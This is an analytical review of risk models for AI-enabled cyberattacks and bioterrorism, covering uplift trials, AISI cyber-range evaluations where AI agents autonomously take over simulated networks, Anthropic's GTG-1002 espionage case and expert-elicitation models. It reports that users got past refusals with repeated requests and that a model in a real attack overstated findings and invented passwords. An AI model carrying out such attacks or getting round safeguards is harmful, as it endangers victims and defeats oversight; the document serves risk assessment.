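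Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. The model estimates an uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 86 per cent chance that the effect is positive and indicates that a threefold effect is unlikely.

The same statistical model estimates that AI makes success in the core sequence only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the 1.4-fold increase for each of three necessary tasks would instead give almost three times. The increases should not be multiplied, because the 1.4 figure is not specific to people who have completed the earlier tasks, and participants worked on several tasks at once.

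The partial results look better for AI. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the stage. The exception was the final stage of one task, for which the models often supplied wrong information. In a different task, a basic one, AI users also succeeded about six days earlier. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

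This is roughly what we would expect from the four-step chain if AI helps with the easier steps and a hard one remains. It isn't proof, because the numbers at the end are so low that any difference there is hard to see. Hong and colleagues also point out that people who get further may eventually finish if they have more than eight weeks. A real attacker might well have more time than that.

### People, chatbots and agents in cyberattacks

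AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models and the other half no access. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked through three chains of exercises, each representing an attack from start to finish.

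Few of the differences in completion were statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. An analyst could not use these figures directly in a chain of probabilities, because an 18-point gain multiplies the completion rate by 9 if it starts at 2.25 per cent but by only 1.3 if it starts at 60.

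The most useful finding for a pathway model is that the novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, but did not make them better at every task. In the equation for expected harm, this looks more like an increase in the number of attackers than in the success of each attempt. Safeguards also had some effect, as half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

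A month later, four members of the same team published a very different result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model work on a computer by itself, using models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and people did little except restart stalled processes. Most participants in the earlier trial, who had eight hours and a chatbot, had failed.

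The second study had no control group, but this mattered little for the harder exercises, which almost nobody had completed before. It also changed the models and the way people used them at the same time. In the trial, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out, and either step could go wrong. The agent removed that bottleneck along with several others. In May 2026, an estimate of what a novice could do with AI based on the trial would have reflected the previous year's tools.

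Sperisen and colleagues caution that the exercises use vulnerable systems that nobody is defending. AI may also help defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

### One system through a whole sequence

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long cyberattacks without people. The typical failures they listed included losing track of an operation's state and failing to recover from simple errors, TechInformed reported in *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Tests at AISI soon made that judgement out of date, at least for simulated networks.

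AISI's best-known test is a cyber range, a simulated company network, called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, across about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the two ranges. Newer models got further, and so did models given more computing. Ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the person running the model.

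Models began to finish the attacks in April 2026:

| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
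| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones shows how a small gain at every step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30 per cent completion rate would imply a 96.3 per cent success rate at each step, and a 60 per cent completion rate would imply 98.4 per cent. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the chance of finishing.

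The steps were probably not equally hard. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the first version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, the unsuccessful attempts would have averaged about 12. The difficult steps therefore seem to come fairly late, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

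The Cooling Tower range shows why analysts should be careful about steps that no one has been able to observe. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this result didn't show how well the model would handle the equipment itself, as The Decoder reported. An analyst might easily have counted the industrial stage as a further barrier. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model completed the whole range in three out of ten attempts.

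Both ranges lacked active defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made its next range, Zero Energy, harder. According to an AISI statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it has stronger security controls, including automated protection on individual computers, and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, failed every run on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

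The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the salary Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, given a 2,000-hour working year. The $168 excludes the cost of getting past a developer's safeguards, which AISI had switched off.

A configuration error gave the Astra models more access to internal systems in these tests than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that they in effect began inside the network. The results are therefore best read as the chance of taking over the network given that the attacker is already inside, nobody is watching and the model doesn't refuse. An attacker who gets that far one time in ten would succeed at most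 one time in ten overall. If the later steps now nearly always succeed, the bottleneck has moved to entry, detection and access to an unrestricted model. AISI plans to test entry with a version of Zero Energy that starts outside the network.

The ranges also measure what a model can do alone. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. For someone with no skills, the two measurements would be almost the same, because that person could have done nothing without the model. A state intelligence service could already break into such a network, so a model would mainly make its attacks cheaper and faster.

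### GTG-1002

The best-documented case outside a laboratory concerns such a group. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. After choosing the targets, the attackers used Claude Code for nearly every phase, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in mainly to approve the move to the next stage. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing.

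Most of this is throughput uplift. The group relied on standard, freely available security tools, and the custom part of its system mostly connected them to the model. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, and their time was the only limit, the same team could have run five to ten times as many operations as it could by hand. The true figure was probably lower because people had to check the model's results. The model often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

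Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence of this, because the people behind it were well resourced and professional, and someone had to build the system, choose the targets and recognise false results. RAND's experiment with novice-level instructions is more relevant. The campaign also has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same people would have broken into without AI, and the account comes from one company that could see only the use of its own model. The campaign does establish that a capable attacker found AI useful at most steps of a real operation, which no test on a simulated network could show.

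### Why one system's successes go together

Before AI, a long attack often needed several people with different skills. If one person in five has each of four skills, and the skills are unrelated, only about one person in 600 has all four. A single AI system with all four skills makes them available to everyone who can use it. The steps then succeed or fail together far more often than when they depended on separate skills.

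Only a test of the whole sequence can show how often an AI system will complete it, because tests of single steps do not show whether the system's failures share a cause. A system that succeeds at each of four steps in 80 per cent of trials will complete all four in 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent of attempts if its failures are unrelated, but in 80 per cent if they all have the same cause, such as a common type of network that it cannot work with.

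A shared weakness can also make the whole sequence fail. The invented results in the GTG-1002 campaign came from a general tendency of the model, so they could appear at any step, and each could cause errors in later steps. Reducing such a tendency makes every step more reliable at once. This may partly explain why completion rates on the ranges rose so suddenly, and why an analyst who projects each step's progress separately is likely to expect a slower change.

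Work from earlier steps can also carry over. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on the progress another model had made in the same system, which saved time and money. In a real network, a second attacker might similarly benefit from an earlier intrusion that the owner had only partly repaired.

Different attackers' attempts also become correlated if they use the same model. In the Zero Energy results, one model failed in every run and two succeeded in every completed run. If 100 attackers use one model against similar networks, their attempts may mostly succeed or fail together. They may all fail until a new version of the model appears, and then most may succeed.

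Attackers who use a closed model for several steps may also lose its help with all of them at once. When Anthropic found the GTG-1002 accounts, it closed them, which ended the attackers' access to its model at every step that relied on it. Closing accounts would not have worked if the attackers had been running an open-weight model on their own machines. In the AISI tests that The Decoder describes, one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

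## Models with a few parameters: epidemics and computer worms

Trials and simulated attacks cover only some of the factors in expected harm. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has published two models that cover the whole calculation with a few parameters, so a reader can check much of the arithmetic by hand. One is about epidemics that a lone attacker starts on purpose, and the other is about computer worms.

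### Six parameters for an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The model is a single product:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

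The first three factors give the number of people who could carry out an attack. The attempt rate converts that into attacks per year, and the last two factors convert attacks into deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and other people who could afford the equipment. The figure after an arrow applies to a future in which AI has passed two thresholds described below.

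| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For each of the three groups, Righetti estimates that an attack has about a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic and that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

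He rates the evidence for each parameter, and it is best at the two ends of the chain. The number of people comes from American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world. The number of deaths comes from records of natural epidemics, since nobody has ever started one deliberately. Even this number depends heavily on a few giant epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares put the average at between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded.

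The evidence for the middle of the chain is weaker. For operational success, Righetti could look at past plots. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who tried to obtain a biological agent succeeded. For laboratory success, he relied partly on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The answers ranged over several orders of magnitude. For the chance of an epidemic, they fell into two clusters, so Righetti gave them little weight and drew mostly on private conversations, whose details he withholds because they are sensitive.

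Laboratory success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of attackers drop out with each doubling of the time required, so only 8 per cent of those who try for a month would continue for a year. Yet the survey's median answers imply that 63 per cent of successes among science graduates would come from people who persist for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

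### What the two AI thresholds change

Righetti defines the thresholds as possible results of a future study. An AI system becomes an "AI Lab Coach" if a randomised trial shows that it enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory within three months. It becomes an "AI Ops Coach" if it enables science graduates to write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

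The laboratory threshold directly accounts for the rise from 1 to 11 per cent among science graduates. Righetti then adds two indirect effects. He doubles the laboratory success rate of PhDs, because a system that good would probably help them too, and he doubles the attempt rate of the other two groups, because people may be more willing to try something likely to work.

The operational threshold changes nothing in the table because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. He expects AI to improve people's planning, but he also expects the newcomers who get through the laboratory stage with AI's help to be less able than those who get through it today. This assumption may be right, but it means the model can't show what an AI system would add if it passed only the operational threshold.

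The row for operational success in the paper's summary table is mislabelled. Righetti defines the parameter as the share of people who succeed given that they could make the virus, but the label describes the share who "would still be caught or stopped". He argues that PhDs succeed more often because they have more plausible reasons for their work. The totals also fit only his definition. If 67 per cent of PhDs and 33 per cent of the others were stopped, as the label implies, about 278,000 people could carry out an attack today, but Righetti reports 89,000. The figure for novices is also inconsistent, at 33 per cent in the summary, 26 per cent in the later tables and 50 per cent at one point in the text.

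### Why the table does not multiply to the published result

With the corrected row, the baseline works out as follows. About 20,000 PhDs, 66,000 science graduates and 66,000 others could carry out an attack. At their different attempt rates, they would make

0.0060 + 0.0020 + 0.0007 = 0.0087 attacks a year.

A fifth of these would become epidemics, which is a 0.17 per cent chance per year, and at 2.5 million deaths each the expected toll is about 4,300 deaths a year. The same sum with AI gives 1.4 per cent and about 34,000 deaths. The published figures are lower:

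| | Baseline (90% interval) | With AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

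Rounding explains some of the gap. For example, Righetti rounded the chance of an epidemic from 16 per cent to 20 per cent. The larger reason is that he ran 100,000 simulations and reported the median, which need not equal the product of the central values, as explained earlier. This is clearest for deaths, where his 90 per cent interval runs from 100,000 to 10 million. A log-normal distribution (a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors) with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million in the table therefore looks like a mean, and multiplying it by a median chance of an epidemic gives neither the median death toll nor the mean.

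The figure of "2,000 expected deaths" is the median of a very lopsided range of possible values. If the results are roughly log-normal, their mean is about four times their median, which gives about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard against expected deaths should use the means.

The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, who each spent about five hours on the task in spring 2025. Their medians are close to Righetti's, but they had read his reasoning and numbers first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They differ from him more on what AI adds than on the total: his median rises by 12,000 deaths a year and theirs by 6,000. The median specialist's estimate rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers gave 90 per cent intervals that didn't overlap.

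All these estimates assume that nobody adds new safeguards. If AI could also help people discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year.

### The attempt rate

In a product, the parameter with the widest relative range contributes most to the spread of the result. For PhDs, the top of Righetti's interval is 100 times the bottom for the attempt rate and for deaths, 10 times for the number of people and for laboratory success, 4 times for the chance of an epidemic, and 2.5 times for operational success. Righetti also attributes the width of his results mainly to the attempt rate among PhDs and to the most severe epidemics. Deaths do not affect the chance of an epidemic, so the attempt rate contributes most to the spread of that estimate.

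The attempt rate also affects which groups account for most of the expected attacks. On the central values, PhDs are only 13 per cent of those who could carry out an attack today but account for 70 per cent of expected attacks, because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. With AI, their share of expected attacks falls to about 18 per cent.

Better laboratory success is the largest single cause of the increase with AI. Alone, it would raise the chance of an epidemic from 0.17 to 0.81 per cent a year, while doubled attempt rates alone would raise it only to 0.23 per cent. Together they would raise it to 1.4 per cent. Nearly half of the marginal risk therefore depends on AI making people more willing to try, and no capability test measures that willingness.

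Righetti estimated the attempt rate from four kinds of evidence. He asked which past attackers might have chosen an epidemic if they had been able to, which gave about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. He compared epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, which gave about 0.1. He multiplied the number of people with certain extreme beliefs by how often extremists act on them, which gave figures as low as 0.00002. Some survey answers for science graduates were as high as 100. He treats the last two methods as lower and upper bounds, but the full range covers a factor of five million.

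More research would not narrow this range easily. Public records miss plots that the police stopped early or the plotter abandoned. For one poison, the records imply about one attempt every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate was above ten a year. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a long-run average can be wrong for any given year.

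Laboratory success is just as contested today, but researchers can test it. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested related tasks and found no sign of a ten-point gain with models from mid-2025. Nobody can run a trial of how many people would want to start an epidemic. Intelligence agencies may have better data on attempts, but those data would still come from a world in which most people expected to fail.

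### Capability, willingness and damage: the worm model

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) model worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They estimate that of the two main precedents, both in 2017, WannaCry did about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

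Their summary identifies developing "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck. These exploits spread without any action by the user, let attackers run code remotely with high privileges, and work against widely used software. The best evidence for this comes from April 2017, when a group published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both worms. Halstead and Righetti are less sure that such exploits are necessary, because expert reviewers suggested other kinds of worm that might do similar damage. They also leave out worms that change their own code after release, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues AI agents make possible.

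The model uses the five RAND classes of attacker described earlier. Capability is the probability that an attacker in the class could launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would do so if able. For each class i,

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

and the expected damage from the first major worm of the year is

[1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)] × damage.

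The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks, and it is the OR formula from fault trees. Halstead and Righetti end their model at the first worm because that worm might prompt better security or encourage imitators, and they could not model either response.

Like the epidemic model, the worm model represents AI's effect with a hypothetical test result, in this case a study finding that frontier AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti assume by default that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Their formula for marginal damage leaves out any benefit to defenders, who could use the same capability to find and repair flaws first.

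The formula multiplies the share of hackers in a class who are capable by the chance that at least one is willing, which can understate the chance that at least one is both. If a quarter are capable and there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one is willing, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 0.21. That is correct if there is never more than one willing hacker. But if ten are willing, and willingness has nothing to do with skill, the chance that at least one of them is capable is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. Halstead and Righetti concede that a separate parameter for the number of attackers would probably have been better.

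### The pilot survey

In summer 2025, eight cybersecurity specialists and 13 superforecasters answered Halstead and Righetti's questions. In a second round that winter, 13 superforecasters answered again but only four specialists did. The researchers recruited whichever specialists they could reach easily, some of whom had commented on drafts of the paper. Respondents did not see the researchers' own estimates, so any agreement with those estimates is stronger evidence than it is for the epidemic model. Respondents estimated capability and willingness but not the damage from a worm, for which the researchers used their own figures.

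The model implies that the AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. If the AI capability was widely available, the median probability of at least one worm doing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median expected damage from all such worms that year rose twofold to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

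People agreed much less about who would attack:

| Chance that at least one would be willing | Halstead and Righetti | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Experienced groups, such as criminal gangs | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Capable states, such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

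The more willing states are to launch a worm, the higher the total risk but the lower the marginal risk from AI. Suppose that only the most capable states could already launch such a worm, and that AI then gives individual professionals the 21 per cent chance worked out above. With the researchers' figure of 3 per cent for those states, AI adds about 21 percentage points to the chance of a worm. With the specialists' 35 per cent, it adds only 14, because in some of the years when a professional would launch a worm, a state would have done so anyway.

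Halstead and Righetti's survey also became outdated quickly. When it began, frontier models were good at finding flaws in software but weak at writing exploits. The median specialist expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, Halstead and Righetti called both forecasts conservative. They did not think AI had met the threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they could not rule out that such a version would meet it.

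### How the two models differ

A capability test affects the worm estimate more than the epidemic estimate. With tens of thousands of professional hackers, somebody is almost certainly willing to launch a worm. History supports this: from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, until better security made it too hard for them. (Most of those worms did not destroy data, so the hackers who wrote them may not all have been willing to.) If the probability that somebody is willing is already close to 1, limited capability holds the risk down, and a test can show when that changes. In the epidemic model, capable people almost never try, and even a perfect measurement of laboratory skills would leave a hundredfold uncertainty about attempts.

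The totals are harder to compare because they count different kinds of harm. Righetti converts his estimate of 12,000 additional deaths into about $100 billion a year by valuing each life at $8.75 million. The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion for worms covers only economic losses from the first attack and excludes effects on health or international relations. These figures therefore don't establish that epidemics are ten or a hundred times as important.

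### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics of such models argue that numerical estimates convey unjustified confidence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that in biology, uncertain data, differences between settings and the hands-on skill in laboratory work make it hard to set a credible baseline or measure uplift. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that people may also give a numerical estimate more weight than it deserves.

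They reply that the alternative is intuition, which is no less biased and much harder to check. Giving a number with an interval makes people state their views precisely, and estimating each parameter separately shows why they disagree. An estimate accurate only to the nearest power of ten can still guide a decision.

The willingness table supports this reply. Two people could both say that criminal gangs "might" release a destructive worm without noticing that one means 4 per cent and the other 90. Now that the table shows the gap, someone can ask whether the superforecasters know of gangs with a motive or have overlooked how often police attention has deterred such gangs. The parameters also show that Halstead and Righetti, the median specialist and the median superforecaster have partly different reasons for broadly agreeing on the size of the risk from worms.

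The objection is stronger against single figures. Righetti's model puts the number of people who could carry out an attack with AI at 981,000, but the paper has no evidence that could distinguish this from 900,000 or 1.1 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent in the web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent in the full paper. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty intervals, but a reader who saw only one pair of numbers would not know that. A range of one in 5,000 to one in 70 a year would describe the baseline more fairly.

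The ratio between the two scenarios is more reliable than either estimate. If attempts are ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, both estimates fall tenfold, and the risk with AI is still about seven times the baseline. The intervals overlap largely because the same unknowns affect both scenarios, so the overlap is not a reason to doubt the increase. But decisions that depend on the absolute level of risk, such as whether a safeguard is worth its cost, would rest on an estimate ten times too high.

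Intervals can be falsely precise too. Halstead and Righetti's own 90 per cent interval for the willingness of experienced groups is 2 to 5 per cent, although they say they have low confidence in it. The median specialist answered 60 per cent and the median superforecaster 90. Righetti's interval for the chance of an epidemic, 10 to 40 per cent, is a compromise between two separate clusters of survey answers, and the true value may well lie in one of them. In both cases, readers would learn more from the competing estimates than from a single interval.

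## Models with many steps: cyberattacks and expert estimates

GovAI's models have so few parameters that one researcher could investigate every parameter. An attack on a company's network may have ten steps that AI could affect, and estimating the effect on each step requires far more numbers than anyone has measured. In December 2025, SaferAI published nine cyberattack models with many such steps. Most of their numbers for attackers with AI are judgements by people or a language model, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers collected those judgements.

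### One scenario without AI

Murray and colleagues work in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Divide each one into the four factors of expected harm, and the chance of success into tactics.
3. Estimate the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

In the scenario that Murray and colleagues describe most fully, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, locking their computers, stealing their data and demanding a ransom. To estimate the number of such groups, they start with about 700 partners of ransomware operators and assume that 200 are groups of this size. They estimate that 80 of these target companies of this size, that 32 of the 80 both lock and steal data, and that about 10 of the 32 get in by the route the scenario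 assumes. They consider anything from 1 to 40 groups plausible.

The model uses 200 attempts per group per year, a figure chosen after trying three methods. These gave 150 based on the group's working capacity, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a group would need to keep going. The last two figures assume that about 10 per cent of attempts succeed, but the finished model puts the success rate at 6.4 per cent, which would raise them to about 550 and 625. An error in the success rate would therefore also affect the estimate of attempts.

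The success rate is the product of nine tactics. (The model treats two preparatory tactics as certain to succeed.)

| Tactic | What the attackers must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% |
| Execution | Run their own programs there | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's rights | 70% |
| Discovery | Learn what the network contains | 80% |
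| Lateral movement | Reach other computers | 65% |
| Collection | Gather valuable data | 90% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with their programs | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Send the data out | 90% |
| Impact | Lock the company's systems | 80% |

The figures for discovery and exfiltration are round numbers chosen to reproduce the published 6.4 per cent. Collection and exfiltration are necessary steps only because the scenario is defined to include theft. If the researchers also counted attacks that lock the computers but steal nothing, the success rate would be about 7.9 per cent.

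A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. Some 30 per cent of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, or $165,000 when spread over all victims. The yearly total is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Murray and colleagues check this estimate against a figure for ransoms worldwide. The ten groups would collect about $20 million a year. They have 100 of an assumed 3,000 people doing this work, so if everyone earned the same, the total would be about $600 million. One company that traces cryptocurrency counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but it can't confirm the individual factors, since half as many groups making twice as many attempts each would give the same total.

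### From a benchmark score to a probability

To account for help from AI, the researchers use two benchmarks. Cybench contains about 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Each expert considers a model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimates how likely the criminal group would be to succeed at a tactic with that model's help. The researchers then repeat the question for increasingly difficult tasks. The answers form a curve that relates benchmark performance to the probability of success. When a new AI model appears, an analyst should be able to use the curve to estimate the new risk without consulting the experts again.

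This requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has no such record, so the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and had a security expert check part of the result.

However, AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench that Murray and colleagues knew of had found five of the flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113, so they looked for the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and none of the harder ones. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

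The benchmarks are also weak evidence about some factors. The researchers had to tie the chance that a victim pays to one of the two, and they chose Cybench because the quality of the encryption might affect the negotiations. Several of their human experts found it hard to infer the chance of a ransom payment from a model's performance on puzzles. A participant in the experts' discussion also pointed out that older AI models tended to be good at many things at once because they learned most of their skills from the same general training. Newer models get more training on technical tasks and may improve at those without becoming better negotiators. A curve that maps benchmark scores to estimates could therefore be right for one generation of models and wrong for the next.

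In their October 2025 simulations, Murray and colleagues used the best systems' scores at the time, which were 55 per cent on Cybench (on 37 of its tasks) and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. Those scores are now out of date. AI systems have since completed simulated 32-step attacks, and the models' "saturated" setting, in which AI can solve the hardest task the experts considered on each benchmark, may now be more accurate than their "current" one.

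The curve ends at the hardest task, so two systems with perfect scores get the same estimate, even if only one of them can also take over a defended network. The analyst then needs a harder test and a new round of questions for the experts, which is the work the curve was meant to save. Simulated networks like AISI's are an obvious replacement, but they will have the same limitation once AI systems complete them every time.

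### Nine experts and fifty questions

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think, and answer again.

For each question, each expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts set their own limits is supposed to reduce overconfidence. They also write down their reasons. Experienced forecasters then lead an online discussion of the disagreements, after which the experts revise their numbers in private. The researchers fit a distribution to each expert's answers and give all nine experts equal weight in the simulation.

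One scenario had ten factors that AI might change and five levels of difficulty for each, so every expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, twice. This took skilled people weeks, so the researchers could do this for only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company.

When the experts discussed the number of groups, some argued that technical skill is not the main thing keeping newcomers out. AI doesn't help newcomers pay the large deposit that a ransomware operator may demand from new partners, or become known to victims, who are more likely to pay a gang they have heard of. Others thought newcomers could manage without an operator, especially in countries with weak policing. The experts agreed that AI would save a great deal of time but disagreed on whether groups would use it to attempt more attacks, since more attacks attract more police attention.

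Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. Some of this is because a probability can't go above 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers were also careless. One expert gave a value that was one-third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

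The researchers also tested whether experts knew when to be unsure. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. The test can't show who was right, since the whole group might have been wrong.

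### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues got their estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it play five roles, including a network defender, a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst, to get a variety of opinions. In each role, the model received the baseline figures, worked through what the benchmark task involved, and gave an estimate with a range. A second round made little difference, so they used only one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

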